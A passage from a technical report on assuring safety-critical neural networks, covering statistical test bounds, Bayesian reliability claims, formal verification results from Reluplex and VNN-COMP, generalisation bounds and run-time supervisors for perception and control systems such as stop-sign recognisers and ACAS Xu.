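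A good development record provides only modest support for such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all n previous projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is only 92%, even if all ten projects were comparable.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. They reject the common reading of these two papers as setting a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per use. Even so, according to their 1993 paper, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ per use for safety-critical software. About 30,000 uses without a failure would support that figure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes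 that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4 but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### The full calculation for a stop-sign recogniser

Testing can easily establish a limit of 0.002 misses per sign, even at the 99.99% confidence that Kläs and colleagues require instead of 95%. At that confidence, a test without misses would need about 4,600 signs. They assume a test on 100,000 photographs of stop signs from German roads, of which the network must miss fewer than 149. A network that truly misses one sign in 1,000 would miss about 100 and pass almost every time.

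This simple version assumes that the car never leaves the conditions for which the developers built the network, that every failure goes unnoticed, and that all labels are correct. The general formula drops the first two assumptions:

p ≤ p_test · (1 − p_out − d) + p_out · (1 − g)

Here p_test is the upper bound from the test, and p_out is the probability that the car meets a sign outside the intended conditions. The component detects and reports a share d of the failures inside those conditions, and it detects a share g of out-of-scope uses. The result p, the probability of a miss without a warning, must not exceed 0.002.

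As described earlier, an out-of-scope probability (p_out) of 0.0005 lowers the permitted p_test from 0.002 to 0.0015. Kläs and colleagues allow for p_out to grow over time as authorities redesign signs and streets change, which lowers the permitted p_test further. Once p_out reaches 0.002, the permitted p_test is zero, and no test result can meet the target.

Detecting failures during operation recovers some of the allowance. In the example, the network misses about 200 of the 100,000 signs, and a detector flags 85 of those misses (42.5%). Because 200 is a small sample, the lower bound on the detection rate d at 99.99% confidence is only about 30%. Setting d to 0.30 raises the permitted p_test to 0.0021.

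Finally, the car can check its position. If half of all out-of-scope uses occur because the car has left Germany, and satellite positioning detects 99% of these, then g is 0.495 and the permitted p_test becomes 0.0025. Kläs and colleagues also recommend software that recognises unfamiliar images, but they leave it out of the calculation. Nobody can measure what share of out-of-scope uses it would catch, because nobody can assemble a representative sample of them.

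Wrong test labels reduce the allowance again, since each might hide a failure. Kläs and colleagues assume that every one does, because images that confuse people are often difficult for networks too. With the error rate of 0.001 mentioned earlier, they subtract 0.001 from each limit:

| Included in the calculation | Permitted p_test, perfect labels | Permitted p_test, 0.1% wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
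| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Detection of failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Position check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

In the simplest case, the network may now miss fewer than 64 of the 100,000 signs instead of fewer than 149. One way to estimate the label error rate is to have several people label the same photographs and count their disagreements, but that count leaves out the errors they all make.

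The limits in the table apply to the upper bound, so the observed share of misses has to be lower than the limit. A network that missed 200 of 100,000 signs would have an upper bound of about 0.0026, which exceeds even the highest limit. A network that passed this test on these photographs therefore could not have produced the 200 misses used to measure the detector. A better network would produce fewer misses, so the developers would need more photographs to measure the detector as precisely.

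Kläs and colleagues also keep a 99.99% confidence level for the combined claim, but only 99.98% is guaranteed. The bounds on p_test and d each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 0.02%. The difference is trivial here but would matter at lower confidence levels. If all five inputs, including the label error rate, were bounded at 95%, the guarantee for the result would fall to 75%. Testers can avoid this by using a higher confidence level for each bound. With five inputs, each would need 99.998% to keep 99.99% overall.

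Statistical methods can give a confidence level for a count of misses, but p_out rests partly on expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues ask for estimates pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence. At 99.99%, experts could be wrong in at most one such judgement in 10,000, and nobody has a track record long enough to show this. The real confidence in the result is probably much lower than 99.99%, mainly because of p_out.

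### What breaks the calculation

The bound holds only if the test photographs resemble the signs the car will meet. Suppose a network misses every sign half hidden by branches, and one sign in 100 on the road is hidden this way. If the testers took their photographs in winter, when the branches were bare, perhaps only one in 5,000 shows such a sign. The network then has a 74% chance of passing the test with 1,500 signs, although its true failure rate is five times the limit.

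Deliberately difficult test images, like those in the road-sign use case, make the measured failure rate too high instead. Sahu and Carlan recommend such images for finding faults and expect measured performance to fall as testers add them. Testers can still estimate the failure rate in service if they know how common each kind of image is there. They measure the failure rate for each kind and average the results, weighted by those frequencies. Otherwise they need a separate test set for measuring the rate.

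Reusing a test set also weakens its result. If 20 candidate networks all miss exactly 0.2% of signs, each has a 5% chance of passing the test with 1,500 signs. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the developers may sincerely present that one as proven. To allow for 20 attempts, they would need 99.75% confidence for each, which takes about 3,000 signs without a miss. Keeping a sealed test set for the final candidate is simpler. Testers also need to fix the number of photographs in advance, because extending the test after every miss gives a bad network extra chances to pass.

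Photographs from the same drive are not independent because, as noted earlier, misses in successive frames of one sign come in runs. If each sign contributes m frames, and ρ is the correlation between the results for frames of the same sign, then n frames carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Take 1,000 signs, with 30 frames of each and no misses. Treating the frames as independent gives a bound of 0.0001. With ρ at 0.5, they are worth only about 1,900 independent frames, and the bound is 0.0016. Signs on the same drive also share the same weather and the same camera, which reduces the information further. Testers can't estimate ρ from a test without misses, since there are no misses to show whether they cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) therefore treats the dependence as a second unknown, the probability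 that the next run fails if the last one did.

Retraining causes the greatest loss of test evidence. A test result applies only to the weights that were tested, and according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they use the version of the software that the claim covers. Even after a small correction, developers can't simply carry over the old results because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, nothing limits how much harm a bad fix can do. If they correct the network after a failed test, they need to test it again, preferably with new photographs, since they may have used the old ones to guide the correction.

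### Adding what is known before the test

The binomial bound doesn't use anything the developers knew before testing, such as how they built the system and how its other safeguards work. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. An assessor expresses it as a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and uses the test results to update those probabilities. But nobody can justify a complete prior. Any prior chosen for convenience contains assumptions that the assessor never meant to make, and when a test produces few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

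Conservative Bayesian inference requires only partial prior knowledge. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is no greater than a goal ε, and a lower bound on that probability. Many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test, and reports that confidence.

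For a test without failures, the worst prior contains just two possibilities. With probability θ, the failure probability is exactly ε, and with probability 1 − θ, it lies just above the limit p that the assessor wants to support. These are the hardest cases to tell apart by testing. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the failure probability is below p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

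Setting this to 95% gives n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and the goal ε is a rate 100 times lower. The table gives the miles needed to show that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. It also applies the formula to the stop-sign recogniser, with a limit of 0.002 and a goal of 0.0002:

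| Confidence beforehand that the goal is met | Miles without a fatality | Stop signs without a miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not used (binomial bound) | 275 million | 1,500 |
| 90% | 69 million | 415 |
| 50% | 273 million | 1,630 |
| 10% | 476 million | 2,850 |

Strong prior confidence shortens the test by about three quarters, but weak confidence makes it longer than the binomial test. For the stop signs, the two tests are the same length when prior confidence is about 56%. At 95%, the formula requires no testing because the assessor is already confident enough in the claim. The method never supports a limit lower than the goal, however long the test.

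The result therefore depends on whether the assessor can justify θ. For cars, Zhao and colleagues point to simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, which engineers may be able to verify by conventional means. For the network itself, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes using proofs that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged. The goal ε is then the share of possible inputs that the proofs don't cover, and θ is the assessor's confidence in the proof tool and in assumptions such as nearby inputs having the same correct answer. Their example uses one-dimensional inputs. A photograph has many thousands of dimensions, so the proofs may leave nearly all possible inputs uncovered. They also concede that nobody yet has a rigorous way to measure θ. The objection from 1993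 still applies, since the development record of neural networks is too short to justify 90% by itself.

A single failure drastically changes how much testing is needed. Starting from 90% prior confidence, the method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about four fatal events per billion miles after one fatality. A uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, requires 1.15 billion. The method requires more because, in the worst case, the assessor believed that the car was either almost perfect or not good enough, and a fatality is strong evidence against the first possibility. Neural networks usually fail a few times in any large test, so the plain binomial bound may be more practical for them.

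The method is more useful for new versions. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the claim, and the developers then retrain its software. If they are certain that version B is no worse, B needs no new miles. If they are 99% sure, B needs 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million. This last figure is more than A needed because the assessor has strong prior confidence in A but only a comparison for B. The same numbers apply when an unchanged car moves to another city. The method thus calculates how many more miles are needed to make up for the uncertainty that retraining introduces, but someone still has to justify the level of confidence used in the calculation.

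In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that careless record-keeping can make even this cautious method too optimistic. They consider a component that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving and can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. The assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the total failure probability is at most about 10⁻¹⁰. The component operates without failure until the assessor reaches 95% confidence, and then it fails once.

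If the log records only "failure", a finite amount of further failure-free operation restores 95% confidence. If the log records the kind of failure, the same prior beliefs give zero confidence, and no amount of further operation can raise it. The assessor never ruled out that a sufficiently reliable component has practically no failures of this kind, so even one such failure could show that the component is not reliable enough. With the less detailed log, this possibility is overlooked, and the claim looks stronger than the assessor's beliefs allow. If the assessor justifies a minimum probability for each kind of failure separately (Salako and Muhammad use 10⁻¹⁵), the amount of further operation needed is finite again.

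A confidence of exactly zero results from an extreme prior, and few assessors would act on it. Recording the kind of failure is still good advice, because a missed danger and a needless intervention have different consequences. The example log contains 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. The ordinary 95% upper bound on the total failure probability is about 0.00018, more than a million times higher than the claimed 10⁻¹⁰.

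Even classifying those 50,000 decisions is difficult. When the component brakes, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Engineers have to simulate the alternative, and Salako and Muhammad's model leaves out errors in that simulation.

### Simulating rare failures

Simulation can also supply the rare situations that road tests seldom contain. The usual technique is importance sampling, in which testers generate dangerous inputs far more often than they occur in reality and then correct for the difference:

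p ≈ (1/n) Σ O(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

As in the first section, O is 1 for a dangerous failure and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is the probability of input x in service. Q(x) is its probability in the simulation.

Suppose one stop sign in 10,000 is half hidden, and the network misses 20% of these signs and no others. Its failure probability is then 0.00002, and testers would need five million ordinary photographs to see about 100 misses. If they simulate signs and make half of them half hidden, they see about 100 misses in 1,000 signs, which is 5,000 times fewer. To correct for the extra half-hidden signs, they weight each miss by the real frequency of such signs divided by the simulated frequency, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure probability is then 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, the same as before.

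This saving depends on knowing which conditions make the network fail. If the network also misses faded signs but the simulator doesn't include fading, the estimate leaves those misses out. The weights also have to be right. If one sign in 2,000 is half hidden, the true rate is five times the estimate. Salako and Muhammad point out that methods of this kind typically need detailed data or a validated simulation model.

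A simulator can also be wrong. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues say developers should establish confidence in both the behaviour the simulator models and the software that runs it. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that the main doubts had shifted to the test equipment and the means of deciding which answers are correct. According to Zhao and colleagues, the self-driving company Waymo had simulated more than ten billion miles by 2020. Ten billion miles without a fatal event would bound the rate of such events at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, but only in the simulated world. If there is a 10% chance that the simulator hides an important kind of failure, and the system must count as unsafe in that case, no number of simulated miles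 can raise confidence in its safety above 90%.

Developers can reduce this doubt by checking the simulator against real images in the situations that matter most. In the example above, about 300 real photographs of half-hidden signs would measure the 20% miss rate to within about five percentage points. Developers could then estimate how common half-hidden signs are by counting them in ordinary recordings. The count takes many recordings, but the network doesn't have to fail in any of them.

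## What can mathematical proof guarantee?

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs, whereas a test on 1,500 photographs covers only those 1,500. Engineers define a set of inputs, state a property that the network's outputs must have, and prove that no input in the set violates it. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, note that such analysis is possible for a frozen network because it behaves deterministically. They add that IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods at high safety integrity levels.

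### Bounding the output of a tiny network

Engineers call the step that replaces a unit's negative total with zero a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with one input x, two such units and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. They can't test every value of x, but they can use its range to calculate bounds on each value in the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This interval bound is correct but too loose to prove the property.

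In fact, y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. For y to reach 2, both units would have to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval bounds do not account for the two units sharing an input, and in a deep network this looseness usually builds up from layer to layer.

Splitting the range of x solves the problem here. If x lies between −1 and 0, h₁ is zero and y is at most 1. If x lies between 0 and 1, h₂ is zero and y is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the property. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, and halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a small image gives about 10²³⁶.

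Linear bound propagation limits each unit with a straight line instead of a constant. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

In the example, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and proves that y is at most 1 without splitting. In larger networks the linear bounds are loose too, and verifiers then split on individual units. One branch assumes that a unit's total is positive and the other that it is negative, so the unit is exactly linear in each. The verifier drops a branch once the bounds prove the property there.

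### ACAS Xu and the search for a counterexample

A verifier can also search directly for a counterexample, an input in the set that violates the property. If a complete search finds none, the property holds. Once the verifier has fixed which units are positive and which are zero, the rest is a linear problem that standard software solves quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ such patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the overall problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

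Their algorithm avoids checking most of the patterns. It lets a unit's input and output disagree temporarily, repairs the disagreement, and splits on the unit only after five repairs. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

They applied it to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which 45 small networks could replace in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. From the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, it scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The results in 2017 were as follows:

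| Property | Networks checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Held in 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | Held in 1, violated in 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Held in all |
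| Six properties about particular situations | 1 for each property | 4 held, 1 violated, no answer for 1 |

Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations were acceptable, because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advisory. The single violation in the last row was a real fault. The network's advice differed from the original table's, as simulations had also indicated, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

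The proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. Computing time rises steeply with the size of the input set. For one situation, proving that the advisory stayed the same took 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01 and 4 hours when it could change by 0.1.

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. At VNN-COMP 2026, an annual competition for these programs, three of them settled all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, with a limit of about two minutes for each combination. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the property held in 139 combinations and failed in 47.

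### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Thirteen verifiers took part. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, but its results varied greatly between types of network:

| Networks | Weights | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
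| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network was among the easiest to verify, so the number of weights does not reliably predict difficulty. The property being checked matters at least as much. The properties for VGG-16 ranged from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 values in the image. For traffic signs, the property was that a classifier would keep its answer if every pixel could change by a small amount. No verifier proved this for any of the images, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for most of them.

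Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network correctly classified 83.5% of test images from ten categories. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the answer would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. It ran out of time on another 6.6%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A wider version of the network classified 85.4% correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3%.

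### When a proof is wrong

Verifiers are programs and have bugs. In the main part of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 verifiers received penalties for wrong or unsupported answers. The winner had one penalty, while Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Unfortunately, the published totals don't separate invalid counterexamples, which waste engineers' time, from false proofs, which can lead engineers to deploy a faulty network.

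The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties in the main part. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

People can detect a false proof only if they find a counterexample or already know the answer. The organisers therefore include some questions with known answers, such as logic puzzles converted into networks, and others with deliberately hidden counterexamples. On the remaining questions, a false proof can easily go unnoticed. The verifier ACT reported that all 200 properties of the vision transformers held, although no other verifier proved more than 123. The people who proposed these questions had already removed those for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the rest may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other questions, so its results on the vision transformers need independent confirmation.

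Another entrant, SobolBox, mainly samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, although its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In one group of questions, it received full credit for 59 such answers, which agreed with the other verifiers but were test results rather than proofs.

Even a correctly proved property can fail on a real computer, because most verification methods assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input x and then subtracts 100,000,000 from the result. With exact numbers the output equals x, so it is provably at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the computer rounds the sum to 100,000,000 and outputs 0.

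Rounding most likely explains a contradiction in the competition's results. In a group of 50 properties about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for proving 34, and two other verifiers received credit for finding violations of 17. These add up to 51, so at least one property counted as both proved and violated. The rules allow this when a counterexample misses the limit by no more than 0.0001 on the reference software.

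Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their results were not guaranteed to be correct because they used rounded arithmetic. Some verifiers now account for rounding, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Even with such proofs, developers would need a new one if they converted the network's weights to 8-bit numbers.

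### Generalisation bounds

Generalisation bounds are theorems about how often a network fails, rather than whether it can fail in a given set of inputs. They put an upper limit on the gap between training error, which is the share of training examples the network gets wrong, and true error, which is the probability that it fails on a new input.

Zhao and colleagues equate true error with the probability of failure on demand used in IEC 61508, and divide it into three parts. Developers cannot reduce the first part, which comes from ambiguous inputs that people themselves label differently. They can reduce the other two, which are the error that even the best network of the chosen architecture would make and the error added if training does not find that network.

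The simplest bound counts the networks that training could have produced. If there are N of them and n training examples, then with confidence 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

A network with one million 32-bit weights has 32 million bits, so N is 2 to the power of 32 million and ln N is about 22.2 million. With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square root is about 10.5, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can never exceed 1. Reducing the gap to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples.

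If the network makes no training errors, a sharper version applies:

true error ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n

With N equal to 1, this gives the familiar 3/n bound for a test without failures. A test set needs so few examples because the developers choose the network before they use the test set. If they use the same examples to choose the network, the number of examples they need grows with ln N.

Compression bounds can shrink the ln N term. If developers can describe the trained network in k bits, using a code they fixed before seeing the data, k · ln 2 replaces ln N. If they compress the million weights to 10,000 bits and the compressed network still makes no errors on 100,000 training examples, its true error is at most 0.069. To reach the stop-sign limit of 0.002, they would have to describe the whole network in about 284 bits, which is roughly the size of nine ordinary weights. The bound applies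 only to the compressed network, which may answer differently from the original.

PAC-Bayes bounds start from a probability distribution P over possible weights, which developers choose before training. After training they choose a second distribution Q, for example the learned weights with some random noise added. The bound applies to the average error of networks drawn from Q:

true error ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

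KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. If this divergence is 5,000 and there are 100,000 examples, the gap is at most 0.16, which is a meaningful limit on the error, unlike the 10.5 from counting. But even if Q never moved from P, this form of the bound would allow a gap of 0.007, more than three times the stop-sign limit.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that generalisation bounds could supply some of the prior knowledge for the conservative Bayesian method described earlier. A bound of 7% or 16% would add little support to a claimed error rate of 0.2%. A test on fresh signs can support that claim for a network of any size. All these bounds also assume that the training examples are independent and as representative as a good test set. Developers often deliberately break this assumption by adding extra examples of rare dangers.

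### Requirements that nobody can write as a formula

Formal verification has a more basic limit for networks that process camera images. To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, engineers would have to define the set of all images that show one. Nobody can define that set with constraints on pixel values, and a program that could decide which images belong to it would be a perfect pedestrian detector.

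Engineers usually prove local robustness instead, showing that no small change to the pixels of one correctly classified photograph alters its classification. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such proofs do not support the claim that a whole autonomous system is robust, and that vision may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety.

The half-hidden stop sign supports their argument. A branch changes many pixels greatly, so the covered sign lies far outside the set of images around a photograph of a clear one. If the network misses the covered sign, engineers might even be able to prove that it still misses it after any small change to the image. Proofs about more realistic changes can cover very little. In one group of VNN-COMP questions, the camera of an indoor robot moves or turns slightly. The best verifiers settled 99 of the 100 questions,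 but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

One way around the problem is to let another network define the images. In another group of questions, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and draws a vehicle ahead at that distance. Each property is that the network being tested estimates the distance correctly, within a margin, for every image the generator can draw from a small range of these inputs. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties and found violations of 12. These proofs concern something that matters for driving, but they cover only images the generator can draw, which may not include, for example, a vehicle covered in snow.

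The objection is much weaker for networks whose inputs are physical quantities. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves accept that engineers can in principle state checkable properties for functions such as planning. Collins Aerospace supplied VNN-COMP with three networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. One type of property requires the estimate to stay within a given range when the readings stay within theirs. Another requires the estimate to move in the right direction when the readings change. Seven verifiers settled all 62 properties, proving 45 and finding violations of the other 17.

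### Proofs about the whole control loop

Correct individual answers don't guarantee safety over time. Proofs in 2017 established that 42 ACAS Xu networks order a turn whenever another aircraft is directly ahead. The aircraft could still collide if the turn comes too late or a later advisory reverses it. A proof that they won't collide has to include how they move.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as two aircraft being within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they could run the network for each grid point instead of analysing its units. For each collision, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept the positions from which the network would have given the advisory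 that led to the collision, and repeated the process from those positions. If the chain reached a starting point beyond the system's range of about 60,000 feet, the rounded system was unsafe.

They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory at once, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed. Even under these favorable assumptions, they could not prove the system safe, and with a finer grid they found collisions in the original system without rounding. They could guarantee safety only for the rounded version with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

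Proofs of this kind also depend on the model of the motion. VNN-COMP includes 80 problems about whether a network can keep a small drone stable. Two verifiers settled all of them, proving 68 properties and finding 12 violations. But the proposers modeled the drone's motion with a second small network trained to imitate it, so the proofs apply to that model. Measurements are needed to determine how closely the model matches a real drone.

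*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) separates the two problems. An earlier proof about the motion of aircraft had established which climb and descent advisories are safe in each situation. Proving that the network always selects one of these advisories then gives a guarantee with no time limit. For level flight, this proof took less than half an hour for each of the networks used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". In another case, the attempt exposed a fault in which the network could advise a climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then a descent at the same rate. Once engineers know which advisories are safe, they can also have a simple program check each one in flight, even if nobody has verified the network.

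## Can redundancy and run-time monitors contain the remaining faults?

If a simple program checks a network's advisories in flight, the network can sometimes give dangerous advice, as long as the rest of the system catches it in time. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, favors an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies only on improving the AI. In the three designs it describes, a simple controller takes over from the network, a supervisor restricts the network's outputs, or several networks vote.

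### A simple controller that takes over

Suppose a neural network steers a warehouse robot using camera images. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, and a short hand-written program compares it with the distance the robot needs to stop. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second each second, the robot needs 1 metre. If the program takes 0.2 seconds to react, the robot travels another 0.4 metres. At this speed, the program therefore disconnects the network and brakes as soon as an obstacle is within 1.4 metres, whether the network overlooked a pallet or chose a bad route.

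Suppose the network steers the robot at an obstacle once in 100 hours, and the scanner, program and brakes together fail to stop it in one of 2,000 such cases. If the two failures are unrelated, the robot hits something once in 200,000 hours. Showing this by testing the network alone would take 600,000 error-free hours. With the takeover function in place, developers need to show only that the network errs less than once in 100 hours, which takes 300 error-free hours. The takeover function must meet most of the safety requirement, and they can build it under IEC 61508, where one failure in 2,000 cases is within the range for SIL 3.

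The calculation does not hold if one cause can make both parts fail. For example, the camera network may miss a glass door, and the laser may miss it too because the beam passes through the glass. The design also needs a safe state that the system can still reach when the takeover begins. A warehouse robot can stop, but an aircraft needs a second controller that can fly it.

### A supervisor that limits the outputs

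A supervisor leaves the network in control but changes any unsafe command. For the robot, the supervisor can calculate the highest speed from which the brakes can stop it within the free distance d, which is √(2ad) for a deceleration a. With 0.5 metres left after allowing for the reaction time, the limit is 1.4 metres per second. The supervisor would then reduce a command of 2 metres per second to 1.4 and leave a command of 1 unchanged.

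A fixed speed limit would be simpler, but one low enough to be safe near obstacles would also make the robot move very slowly through empty aisles. ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that such limits can leave the network doing little more than imitating the limiter.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, analysed a supervisor for a hypothetical flight test. A network flies an aircraft into formation with a piloted one, and the supervisor keeps the two apart and inside the permitted airspace. It chooses the command u closest to the network's command u_des that satisfies every safety constraint:

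minimise ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i

Here x is the state of the aircraft, such as its position and speed. Each constraint BCᵢ limits how quickly the aircraft may approach a boundary, because an aircraft can still be at a legal distance when it is already too late to avoid a collision. A monitor backs up the supervisor by handing control to a safety pilot if the aircraft leaves a restricted range of speeds and angles. The pilot can also take over at any time.

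The analysis identified six hazards and 14 common scenarios that could lead to them, including the loss of satellite positioning. It also found ways the supervisor itself could fail. It might send a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots, or take too long to compute a safe command. A pilot might switch it off and then on again when the aircraft are already too close. The most serious weakness may be that the network, the supervisor and the monitor all receive the same position reports, so one wrong report can cause errors in all three. The pilot can also look out of the window, which is one reason the plan allows flights only by day and in clear weather.

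Hobbs and colleagues require the supervisor to act only when necessary, and they let the designers set the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed dangers. Nobody had flown the test, so the analysis shows what could go wrong but not how often the supervisor would prevent a collision.

*Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes protective measures around a learned planner that moves a factory robot's arm near a worker. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure made the system safer, and all of them together worked best. In some scenarios, however, the measures responded to false alarms, stepping in when the planner would have finished the task safely by itself. The institute calls the lost productivity acceptable but gives no figures for it.

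### Several networks that vote

Takeover and supervision both depend on a check that is simpler than the network's task. The robot has one because a laser measures distance directly, but a program checking whether a photograph contains a stop sign would itself have to recognise stop signs. A map can help, but it may be out of date. ISO/IEC TR 5469 allows the monitor to be another AI component. If they use one, developers have to justify how independent it is of the first.

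Running three copies of the same network doesn't provide that independence. The copies protect against a flipped bit in one computer's memory, but if the weights make the network miss a half-hidden sign, all three copies miss it and the vote is unanimous. Sharing even a small part of a design can have this effect. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checks on a catalogue of satellites that both imported the same table of status codes. Both checks repeated any mistake in the table, so comparing them could never expose it. Someone found the mistakes only by going back to the catalogue's own definitions.

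Developers can instead build networks that differ from one another. ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. With three such networks, the car can stop when at least two report a stop sign. With only two, it can stop when either reports one. The car then misses a sign only if both networks miss it, but it also stops for every false alarm from either network. Requiring both to report a sign reduces false alarms but increases misses.

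How much this helps depends on how often the networks fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for programs written separately to the same specification, and the same mathematics applies to networks. Let θ(x) be the share of all the networks that developers might produce for a task that fail on input x. It measures how difficult the input is. If two networks are chosen at random and independently, then

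P(both fail) = Σ P(x) · θ(x)² = μ² + σ²

where μ is the average failure probability and σ² is the variance of θ across the inputs. The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally difficult. Separate development doesn't change this, because a sign behind a branch is hard for every team's network.

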